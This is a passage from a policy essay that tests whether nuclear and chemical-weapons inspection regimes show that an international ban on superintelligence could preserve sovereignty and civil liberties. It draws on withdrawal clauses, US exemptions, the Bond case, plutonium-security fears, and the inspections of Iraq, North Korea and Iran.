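Governments can also vet individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors. The Director General condemned the decision, saying it removed about a third of the agency's core group of experts for the country, but the safeguards agreement allowed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, in that members may strike names from the list of inspectors in advance but may not remove anyone from a team once they have received notice of its inspection. The American law that implements the Additional Protocol bars inspectors who are citizens of countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

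Managed access and reciprocity limited what inspectors saw and how hard they pushed. The last protection was the right to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START all let a party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing state was the only judge of whether they had. Other agreements have required longer notice:

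| Agreement | Notice required | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, 2003, though other members have never agreed on its status |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | None |
| New START | 3 months | None before it expired |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2020, and Russia, 2021 |
| European Union | 2 years, unless the parties agree otherwise | United Kingdom, 2020 |

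Lodge won his point about withdrawal, and the final version of the League's Covenant let members leave on two years' notice. The Senate still rejected the Covenant. In 1933, Japan and Germany both announced that they were leaving the League.

Withdrawal clauses answer Lodge's fear better than the *Wimbledon* judgment does, because they concern what a state can do rather than how lawyers describe it. But a state can also use them to escape its obligations. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that only one day of the notice period remained, and left. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

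### American exemptions

Some of the most powerful states relied on their right to withdraw and also arranged for the rules to apply less to them.

When the United States brought its Additional Protocol into force in January 2009, it accepted the whole model text, except that the IAEA gets no access to activities "with direct national security significance" or to places and information associated with them. The American government decides which activities qualify and does not have to prove to the agency that they do. China and Russia accepted much less of the model, mainly reporting on their nuclear dealings with other countries.

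These exclusions barely weakened the inspection system. Safeguards exist to stop states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty already recognizes the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear powers. Finding an American nuclear weapon would therefore not have revealed a treaty violation. The United States accepted the Protocol mostly as a gesture of fairness toward countries such as Germany and Japan, whose companies had to deal with inspections while their American rivals did not.

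The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same prohibitions to every member and forbids reservations to its articles, so a country cannot join while opting out of one of them. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 with 28 conditions, and in 1998 Congress limited inspections through the law that carried it out. That law lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. It also forbids sending samples collected during an inspection to any laboratory outside the country.

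The rule on samples may matter as much as the power of refusal. The OPCW uses approved laboratories in many countries so that no single government controls the result. If inspectors took a suspicious sample at an American plant, other countries would have to trust laboratories on American soil to analyze it. Supporters of the convention warned that other governments would copy both provisions.

No president is known to have refused an inspection on these grounds. A refusal would be legal under US law but would still breach the convention, because a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty. Other members have tolerated the US law, perhaps because nobody has yet had to test it.

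### Brazil's screens

Brazil was not one of the recognized nuclear powers, and it bargained for a smaller exemption. Its enrichment plant at Resende uses centrifuges that the Brazilian navy developed. In 2004 IAEA inspectors found that panels hid the machines from view. Brazil said it was protecting an original design from commercial competitors. Some outside experts suspected that the panels might hide foreign technology, and others worried about the example this set for Iran, which was then arguing with the agency over its own centrifuges.

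The two sides reached a compromise late that year. Brazil kept the centrifuges out of sight but uncovered more of the pipes and valves around them, so that inspectors could follow the uranium into and out of the machines. That was enough because inspectors can tell whether any uranium has gone missing by measuring how much enters and leaves and how enriched it is, without knowing how the machines work.

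Brazil still refuses to sign an Additional Protocol. In its 2008 national defense strategy, it declared that it would accept no extra restrictions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. Brazil objects to unequal treatment as much as to the loss of secrecy. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which gives its navy a reason to limit inspectors' access.

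Brazil and Argentina created a regional alternative to relying only on international inspectors. Until the 1980s, both were ruled by generals and had secret enrichment programs, and each distrusted the other. After civilian government returned, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro, whose inspectors from each country check the other's plants. The IAEA also carries out its own inspections, under an agreement among the two governments and the two agencies that took effect in 1994.

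As under New START, inspectors in the neighbors' arrangement knew that their own country would be inspected too. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, adopted rules for selling enrichment technology that accept a regional system of this kind while a buyer has no Protocol in force. But ABACC mainly checks material that the two states have declared, and it has no equivalent of the Protocol's right to ask about an undeclared building. It therefore does more to make up for a lack of trust between the neighbors than to replace the Protocol.

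### Whether the exemptions were necessary

Japan's case suggests that strong states can accept intrusive inspections and stay sovereign. Japan has a large nuclear industry, including a plant built to separate plutonium, and since 1999 it has accepted an Additional Protocol with no national-security exclusion. Germany and Canada have also accepted one without that exclusion. Inspectors can visit a workshop in Osaka at a day's notice, but few people would argue that such access makes these countries less independent than Brazil, which has not accepted an Additional Protocol.

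The exemptions brought in the United States, whose Senate would probably not have approved either agreement without its conditions. Britain and France joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same terms as other members, with no refusal clause like the American one. Countries with and without exemptions have therefore remained sovereign, although none has ever undergone a challenge inspection that would test this.

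The United States exempted its military nuclear sites from IAEA inspection, yet for nine years it let Russian officers inspect covered warheads inside its missile bases. It accepted the Russian visits because Americans could inspect Russian warheads in return, whereas an IAEA visit to an American weapons laboratory would have given the United States almost nothing. Secrecy can hardly explain the difference, since Russian officers were more dangerous visitors than IAEA inspectors.

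### Whether an AI prohibition could allow the same

An AI prohibition could keep several of these protections. Governments could vet inspectors and hold seats on the body that employs them. Daley sketches an agreement between the United States and China in which each country would declare large training runs in advance. National law, not the treaty body, would bind the companies. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports and request managed access only when the evidence suggested cheating. Little in that design would conflict with the view of sovereignty in the *Wimbledon* judgment.

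However, Daley's agreement gives warning of training runs without forbidding them. He doubts that a leading state would join if it expected its lead to become decisive and lasting, because warning would help only its rival. Getting states to consent to a ban would be even harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived although India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons, but advocates of a ban who think a single superintelligence could end humanity cannot disregard a country that declines to sign.

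The American exclusion for national security would not work under a ban on superintelligence. It is harmless in the nuclear case because the United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons, but nobody would be allowed to have superintelligence. The countries most likely to demand the exclusion are also the ones with the most chips, and a government could call almost any advanced AI project a matter of national security. If military data centers were exempt, the ban would push the most dangerous work into them. The New START example suggests that Washington and Beijing might accept inspectors at such sites if each gained the same access to the other's.

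Withdrawal raises the hardest problem. North Korea tested its first bomb more than three years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that left an AI prohibition with its data centers intact could start a training run the same day, and the run might take weeks or months. Three months' notice would be shorter than some of the runs it was meant to warn of. A longer period, such as the European Union's two years, is compatible with sovereignty by any ordinary standard. But a notice period depends on the state keeping its promise, as Russia's suspension of New START showed.

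Negotiators could try to make leaving slower in practice as well as in law. They might require members to keep most of their chips in another country, or to use chips that stop working unless foreign officials regularly renew their authorization. Either arrangement would give other governments time to react. It would also let them shut down machines that a country's hospitals and banks might depend on by then, a power no state gave its inspectors under the three regimes. A country that accepted this would still be sovereign in the sense the judges used in 1923, much as Panama was.

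## Whether inspections increased control over citizens

A country can stay sovereign while its people have no freedom. North Korea's citizens, for example, cannot remove their rulers. The third premise of the argument from precedent, that inspection regimes did not lead toward authoritarian control, therefore needs its own evidence.

Inspections might have increased control over citizens in two ways. An inspectorate could gain powers until it governed people directly, the outcome Thiel describes. Or it could stay weak while national governments cited their treaty duties to justify searching, prosecuting or silencing citizens more freely than before.

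### An inspectorate that becomes a ruler

Governing people requires the power to make laws for them, tax them and imprison them. None of the 23 articles of the IAEA's Statute creates a tax, a police force or a court that could try a person. The IAEA has used gun licenses to explain how rules for citizens differ from rules for states. A legislature can decide by majority vote that citizens need a license to own a weapon, and it has police to enforce the rule. Rules that bind states are made differently, and the agency could not force its way in when North Korea refused its inspectors.

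Every step that follows a violation is directed at a government. If a state ignores the Board's call to correct the violation, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance to it, as well as report the case to the Security Council (Fisher, 2023). The agency has seldom reached that stage. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna center for research on disarmament, counted six cases of non-compliance in the agency's first 65 years. The Board found Iran in breach again in June 2025.

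The OPCW has a similar range of penalties, and the best-known example is Syria's loss of its vote. Both organizations depend on dues from their members and have no power to tax, so the OPCW had to pause operations in 2026 when one member was late in paying.

Member governments choose the heads of both bodies and can remove them. In 2002 the OPCW's members voted out its first Director-General, José Bustani, under heavy American pressure. But ordinary people have no vote in these decisions, and many of the governments that do were never freely elected. Inspectors also have legal immunity, so a factory worker wronged by an inspector usually could not take the case to court.

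These gaps matter little while inspectors have so little power. They would matter much more if an AI treaty let an inspectorate shut down a country's chips, because it would have something like a ruler's power but only the accountability of a technical agency. The IAEA and the OPCW have never had that power, so their records don't show how an inspectorate would use it.

### Warrants for foreign inspectors

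When the Senate considered the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Americans argued about the danger that the treaty would increase their own government's power. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and judges normally issue search warrants only when there is probable cause to suspect a crime. The OPCW picks many of the chemical plants it inspects partly at random, without suspecting their owners of a crime.

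The Supreme Court had already held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that building inspectors needed a warrant if the occupant refused to let them in. A judge could grant this "administrative warrant" if the inspection plan was reasonable, without evidence against that particular occupant. The Senate made warrants a condition of its approval of the convention, and Congress wrote the details into the 1998 law that implemented it.

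Under that law, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, they must go to a judge. For a routine inspection, they must show that the plant is subject to inspection, that the OPCW chose it by the convention's procedures, and what the team wants to see. For most plants, they must also show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. A further cap limits the two largest groups of plants, those with Schedule 3 chemicals and those with other organic chemicals, to 20 inspections a year nationwide.

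A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. That is a much stricter standard, because an American judge would have to see evidence of a violation, and a foreign government might be unwilling to reveal the intelligence behind its accusation. If the judge refused, the inspectors could not enter. The United States could then argue that the convention allows for constitutional rules on searches.

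Once inside, inspectors may examine records and equipment that bear on compliance. Unless the convention requires it, they may not look at prices, personnel files, research data or patents, or search people and their cars. Congress also required an FBI agent to accompany each team and barred employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from joining. The ban was presumably meant to keep a treaty visit from becoming a general search for violations. The FBI requirement fits that purpose less well. Congress later wanted to know how the bureau would pay for the work, according to the U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections*.

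The protections are limited. The judge hears only the government's side unless the government asks for a fuller hearing, and must "promptly issue" an administrative warrant if the paperwork is in order. Once the warrant is issued, it is illegal to willfully block the inspectors. In Britain, a minister authorizes inspections under the Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 without first going to a judge.

The convention created new powers to enter private property, which critics can fairly count as an increase in control over citizens, but these powers are small. American chemical plants already have to admit fire, workplace and environmental inspectors, who check for more things than the convention's inspectors do and can impose fines.

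### A poisoning in Pennsylvania

The most striking use of the 1998 law against an American did not involve inspectors. The convention requires each member to apply its prohibitions to individuals through criminal law. Congress did this by making it a crime to use a chemical weapon, defined as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, with exceptions for peaceful purposes.

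In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her best friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond ordered chemicals, partly over the internet, and tried 24 times to poison her friend by putting them on her doorknob, car and mailbox. According to The Washington Post, the victim suffered only a burn on her fingers, and local prosecutors did not pursue charges but suggested she call federal officials. Postal inspectors set up surveillance and identified Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence.

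According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, the appeals court conceded that the law's breadth turned every kitchen cupboard into a potential weapons cache, but still upheld the conviction. In June 2014 all nine Supreme Court justices voted to overturn it, six of them because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a purely local crime. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that preventing chemical warfare "does not require the Federal Government to reach into the kitchen cupboard".

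The other three justices, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the law plainly covered Bond and was therefore unconstitutional. The ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes Scalia's complaint that the majority "reasons backwards", finding a clear text ambiguous because it disliked the result. Thomas wrote that the power to make treaties does not extend to purely domestic affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court's record of the case, *No. 12-158*, shows that he and Scalia joined each other's opinions and that Alito joined parts of both.

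This disagreement stems from *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty. Lower courts had ruled that Congress could not pass a similar law without one. A treaty can therefore give the American government powers over its citizens that it would otherwise lack. The majority in *Bond* could have limited this principle but did not.

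*Bond* is good evidence that a government can use an arms-control law for a purpose its drafters never intended. It is weaker evidence of oppression, since poisoning a neighbor was already a crime under state law. The courts corrected the mistake, but only after two rounds in the appeals court and two in the Supreme Court. Many parties to the convention have no court that would have done the same.

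The Senate had attached many pages of conditions to the convention, but the Congressional Research Service notes that none dealt with the criminal penalties. The debate was mostly about protecting businesses from foreign inspectors. An AI prohibition would also need criminal law, and a definition of forbidden computing as loose as the one for chemicals could cover many ordinary computers.

### Policing plutonium

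Lawyers and journalists who studied nuclear power in the 1970s made a much darker prediction, best stated in *Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975), a comment in a Harvard law journal. The American government was considering whether to let companies separate plutonium from used reactor fuel and put it into new fuel. If it did, plutonium would travel between storage sites, factories and power stations, and a thief would need only a few kilograms to make a bomb.

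Accounting alone could not prevent theft, because the rules tolerated an error of 0.5%. A plant that handled 1,600 kilograms of plutonium a year could have lost 8 kilograms within that limit, and 8 kilograms is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. The authorities would therefore also have to watch people. Congress had already allowed investigations into the "character, associations, and loyalty" of those who handled plutonium in 1974. At a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, managers gave workers lie-detector tests that included questions about union membership, contact with reporters, anti-nuclear activities and affairs with colleagues. The company demoted those who refused.

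Ayres expected informers and wiretaps outside the plants. An adviser's report to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, had recommended infiltrating groups that might try to steal nuclear material. He doubted that judges would limit the wiretapping, because they had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972.

He thought a successful theft would be worse for civil liberties. Plutonium is hard to detect through a container, so police would have to enter buildings and search them by hand. He read *Camara*, the building-inspection case, as allowing a judge to authorize the search of an entire neighborhood. If the thieves threatened to set off a bomb within hours, he expected brutal interrogations and martial law.

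Robert Jungk, an Austrian writer, made a similar case in Europe in his 1977 book on the *Atomstaat*, or nuclear state. He argued that a society dependent on nuclear power would have to treat its workers and protesters as security risks. The case of Klaus Traube, a manager in the West German nuclear industry, seemed to support his argument. At the start of 1976, the domestic intelligence service hid a microphone in Traube's house because a man he knew had taken part in a terrorist attack. *Time* reported that the government feared a physicist who could build an atom bomb had passed his knowledge to radicals. Traube lost his job, and the interior minister later cleared him. In December 1977, members of the Bundestag were still asking whether anyone had paid for secret files on the case.

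By 1981 American lawyers were treating the conflict between nuclear security and civil liberties as a general one. *The Setting* (1981), the introduction to a New York University symposium, called the nuclear industry's emphasis on security "inherently hostile" to the American tradition of civil liberties. Diamond (1981), a Newsday reporter, noted that the rules for guarding nuclear plants provided for surveillance systems and, when necessary, deadly force. Shattuck (1981) placed nuclear power within the "national security state", alongside the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. In more measured terms, *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* (Barton, 1981) warned that even a brief emergency could set lasting precedents in court and in the habits of officials, and could lead the public to demand wider government powers.

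Most of what Ayres feared did not happen. The United States put off commercial plutonium recycling in 1976 and 1977, and the industry never developed there. Britain passed a law in 1976 that let the constables guarding its nuclear sites carry guns. France and Japan went on to recycle plutonium and remained democracies with working courts. But his fears have not been fully tested, because nobody is publicly known to have stolen enough plutonium for a bomb. No government has therefore had to choose between protecting a city and respecting the Fourth Amendment or its local equivalent.

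### Presidents and secrets

Other writers blame nuclear weapons for changing how the United States is governed. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project, with its hidden budget and towns, became the model for a presidency that acts in secret and tells Congress afterward, if at all. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry argues that weapons that let one person kill millions within minutes are incompatible with government by consent, because neither the legislature nor the public has any part in the decision.

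Nuclear secrecy laws also restrict private citizens. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers nearly all information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their material. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified paper.

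In 1979 a federal judge used this law to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a private company's method for enriching uranium with lasers, apparently the first time it had classified privately developed technology.

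This law is a bigger concern for defenders of a ban on superintelligence than anything inspectors have done. The If Anyone Builds It page says that limits on AI research need not be more invasive to the average person than controls on the spread of nuclear weapons technology. That is probably true of the average person, but those controls include a rule that a physicist's own ideas can belong to the state, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop research. Far more people can write a training algorithm than can design a warhead, and their work has many harmless uses.

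### What caused the loss of liberty

The word "safeguards" causes confusion here because Ayres and other American writers of his time used it for a government's own measures against theft, not for the IAEA's checks on governments. The incentive to use lie-detector tests in Oklahoma would have been just as strong without international inspections.

The order of events also suggests that inspection was not the cause. Congress passed the restricted-data rule eleven years before the IAEA existed. The 1946 act forbade sharing industrial nuclear information with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place, so the lack of inspection was itself a reason for secrecy. West German agents bugged Traube a year before West Germany's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect, although European Community inspectors were already visiting the country's plants.

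Comparisons between countries tentatively suggest the same. India has nuclear weapons, keeps its military sites closed to the IAEA, and has a 1962 law that lets the government restrict nuclear information. Canada and Japan have no nuclear weapons and accept some of the widest inspections in the world, and neither has built much of a nuclear security state. However, India has fought wars with two nuclear-armed neighbors, which might explain its secrecy just as well.

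A similar pattern has appeared in AI. Astral Codex Ten recounts how about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the police to a ChatGPT user's violent posts. The company decided against it, and the user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI was monitoring its users because of what they might do with ChatGPT or reveal to it, not because a treaty required it.

Ayres concluded that if dangerous materials cause most of the damage to liberty, keeping them out of circulation may protect it. He wanted the government to refuse licenses for plutonium recycling at least until it had weighed the harm to civil liberties, because he thought that once plutonium was moving around the country, each new police power would seem impossible to argue against. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a ban can be unobtrusive only if it comes early. If it came late, dangerous software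 might already be on many private machines, and officials might search for it as they would for stolen plutonium in Ayres's account.

The Supreme Court had upheld a warrantless search of a licensed gun dealer's storeroom, partly because the dealer had chosen to enter a closely regulated business. Ayres also pointed out that this reasoning cannot justify searching the dealer's neighbors, who made no such choice. A company that builds a giant data center resembles the gun dealer, but the owner of a home computer does not.

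### How much a clean record can prove

Even if the Additional Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START never led to authoritarian control, three cases are too few to show that the risk is low. If each regime independently had the same probability *p* of leading to authoritarian control, the chance that none of the three did so would be (1 − *p*)³. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. By the usual statistical standard, then, we could not rule out that such regimes lead to authoritarian control more often than not.

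More cases would help, but slowly:

| Independent cases, none of them bad | Highest rate still compatible with the record (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |

Miars and colleagues scored about thirty-three agreements for their verification index, and several of those had hardly any inspections to judge. Someone who started with no opinion could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three cases with no bad outcome, the rule puts the chance that the next regime turns out badly at one in five.

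The three cases are not independent either. The United States and Russia helped negotiate all three, and diplomats carried ideas such as managed access from one negotiation to another. If the good outcomes have a common cause, the record is closer to one case than three, and the bound moves toward 95%.

The tally also depends on what counts as a bad outcome. Nobody thinks that any of the three regimes produced a totalitarian state. But Russia became far more repressive while New START was in force, and leaving that out of the tally requires a judgment that the treaty did not cause it, which seems right. If *Bond* counts as a step toward authoritarian control, the tally is one in three, and the upper bound rises to about 86%. I think most people would call *Bond* an abuse that a court corrected, but a critic of a ban could reasonably count it as such a step.

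The cases were also selected in two stages. Governments accepted these regimes because they were mild and rejected the stricter Baruch Plan. Defenders of a ban then chose their examples from the accepted regimes. A ban strict enough to catch every violator might have more in common with the rejected proposals, which were never implemented, so there is no record of their effects on citizens.

All this is mainly a reason not to treat the precedent as a forecast. Defenders who claim only that monitoring need not lead to authoritarian control would learn more from how the inspection regimes avoided it than from how many did. Negotiators could write another treaty that keeps the warrant rules, closes the same records to inspectors and gives them no power to arrest.

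A better test would check whether measures of civil liberties fell after countries adopted the Additional Protocol, compared with countries that had not yet signed. This comparison is possible because states adopted the Protocol in different years, and a few, such as Brazil and Egypt, never did. The result would still be hard to interpret because several Central European countries brought the Protocol into force in the years just before they joined the European Union, and either step could have affected how their governments treated their citizens.

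## Whether inspections let strong states control weaker ones

The argument from precedent relies on inspection regimes that governments chose to join. Its defenders say much less about Iraq, North Korea and Iran, where inspectors became caught up in conflicts with far stronger states. Two of those conflicts ended in war. Inspections can help a country's enemies without making its people less free, so these cases are relevant to the claims about both sovereignty and authoritarian control.

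### Inspecting a defeated country

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire in Resolution 687 of April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometers. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the rest. The Council would keep its embargo on Iraqi oil until both could report that Iraq had complied.

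In August 1991 the UN Security Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any place, record or vehicle in Iraq. Iraq had none of the protections that other states negotiated, such as managed access, a say in running the inspectorate or a right to leave. The United States lent UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate, a U-2 spy plane to photograph the country. When inspectors found nuclear documents in Baghdad that September, Iraqi soldiers held 44 inspectors in a parking lot for four days before Iraq gave way.

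UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq worked well as disarmament. They led to the supervised destruction of about 690 tons of chemical agents and exposed a biological weapons program that Iraq had denied until 1995. But UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which kept paying them, and some of those governments had aims beyond disarmament.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, after the commission's chairman reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's monitoring system and listened to the Iraqi military for about three years without telling the UN. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who had led inspection teams, said that inspectors began the eavesdropping to catch Iraqi units moving evidence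 ahead of a visit, and that Washington later took it over. The units that hid documents also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepts could help find the documents or help kill him. Rolf Ekéus, who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and others had pressed it for information outside its mandate, including Saddam's whereabouts.

Iraq never let UNSCOM back. The Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors worked for the UN itself, and Iraq admitted them in November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. In less than four months they made 731 visits to 411 sites. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program. The head of the body that had replaced UNSCOM said he needed months, not years, to finish its work. The United States and Britain invaded on March 20 without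 the Council's authorization and occupied Iraq until June 2004. American search teams later concluded that Iraq had no weapons stockpiles and had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

Inspections did not cause the 2003 war, and the inspectors' findings weakened the case for it. But the findings did not protect Iraq, because the invading governments were free to disregard them. Defenders of a ban on superintelligence can fairly answer that Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and that its inspections were terms of a ceasefire, not of an ordinary treaty. Still, a country that refused to join an AI prohibition would probably face terms closer to those of Resolution 687 than to those of the Additional Protocol.

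### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea and Iran clashed with inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which treats its members unequally by design. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards. In return, members may share peaceful nuclear technology, and all promise to negotiate "in good faith" toward nuclear disarmament.

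The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and assigns nobody to check progress toward it. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which gave up the leverage that periodic renewal would have provided. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto any Council penalty for breaking the treaty.

The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through cuts by Washington and Moscow, but none of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers has given up its weapons. India refused to join the treaty because it considered it discriminatory, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, allowed India to buy reactors and fuel for civilian use, which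 gave it most of the benefits of membership without requiring it to give up its weapons.

Weaker states helped create this arrangement and had reasons to want it. Ireland first proposed such a treaty in 1958, and Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their region before the treaty was finished. A small country usually has more to fear from a neighbor's nuclear weapons than from inspections. For decades the IAEA also spent much of its effort on Japan, Canada and West Germany, because they had large nuclear industries. The arrangement is unequal mainly in who is exempt and who decides on punishment.

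### North Korea's refusal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel once, in 1990. Inspectors tested that claim by dating the plutonium in samples from the plant. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations over several years, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared.

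American satellite photographs showed what looked like two disguised waste stores in North Korea, whose contents could have settled the question. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea said they were military sites and accused the agency of acting on an enemy's intelligence. The accusation was partly true, since the photographs came from the United States, but their source didn't make them inaccurate.

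North Korea refused the inspection and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. In May the Security Council called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions, and even so, China abstained. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but expected a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. It instead negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium program under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

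That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Critics of a ban on superintelligence conclude that the treaty restrained only states that had little desire for the bomb. Defenders point out that North Korea, though highly motivated, still took 21 years after joining the treaty to conduct its first test.

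The inspectors had caught North Korea's false declaration from tiny samples, but the response of stronger states failed, largely because North Korea could do terrible harm to a neighbor. Iraq could not make a comparable threat in 2003. North Korean officials have cited Iraq as a reason to keep their weapons, along with Libya, whose government fell in 2011 after giving up its nuclear program.

### Iran before the bombing

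Iran's secret enrichment program became public in 2002. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. As Wasil recounts in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), the sanctions led to negotiations and, in 2015, to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran agreed to limit its enrichment and accept very extensive inspections, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions.

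The JCPOA did more than the Additional Protocol to prevent stalling. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a dispute about access to an undeclared site within 14 days, a commission of eight members had seven more days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to carry it out. The commission, made up of Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, needed only five votes to decide. The five Western members could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China.

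The parties also agreed on a way to restore UN sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Without this rule, Russia or China could have blocked the sanctions indefinitely.

The United States left the JCPOA in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Washington considered the agreement too generous and too weakly verified. It suffered no penalty for leaving. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The IAEA still inspected Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, even though Iran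 no longer applied the Additional Protocol.

### Iran after the bombing

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing the next day. Most of the later dates for 2025 in this table come from an IAEA report of November 2026, whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak says it obtained:

| Date | Event |
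|---|---|
| June 13–24, 2025 | Israel bombs Iran; the United States strikes three nuclear sites on June 22 |
| End of June | The IAEA withdraws its inspectors for their safety |
| July 2 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| September 9 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how inspections could resume |
| September 28 | UN sanctions return through the JCPOA's anti-veto device |
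| November 20 | The Board asks for regular reports on Iran's uranium; Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel start a new war, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei |
| June 2026 | Washington and Tehran sign a 14-point memorandum on ending the war |
| July 10 | Donald Trump says the ceasefire is over |
| September | The Board refers Iran to the Security Council |

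The June memorandum briefly raised hopes of renewed inspections. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, expected them to go ahead, but AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported the same day that Tehran would allow them only after a final deal. No final deal was ever reached.

The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nobody outside Iran knows what happened to the enriched uranium. Murphy (2026) reported on November 19, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the strikes. The IAEA had last verified 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is enough for ten bombs if enriched further, by its yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb. Inspectors can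 still visit the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

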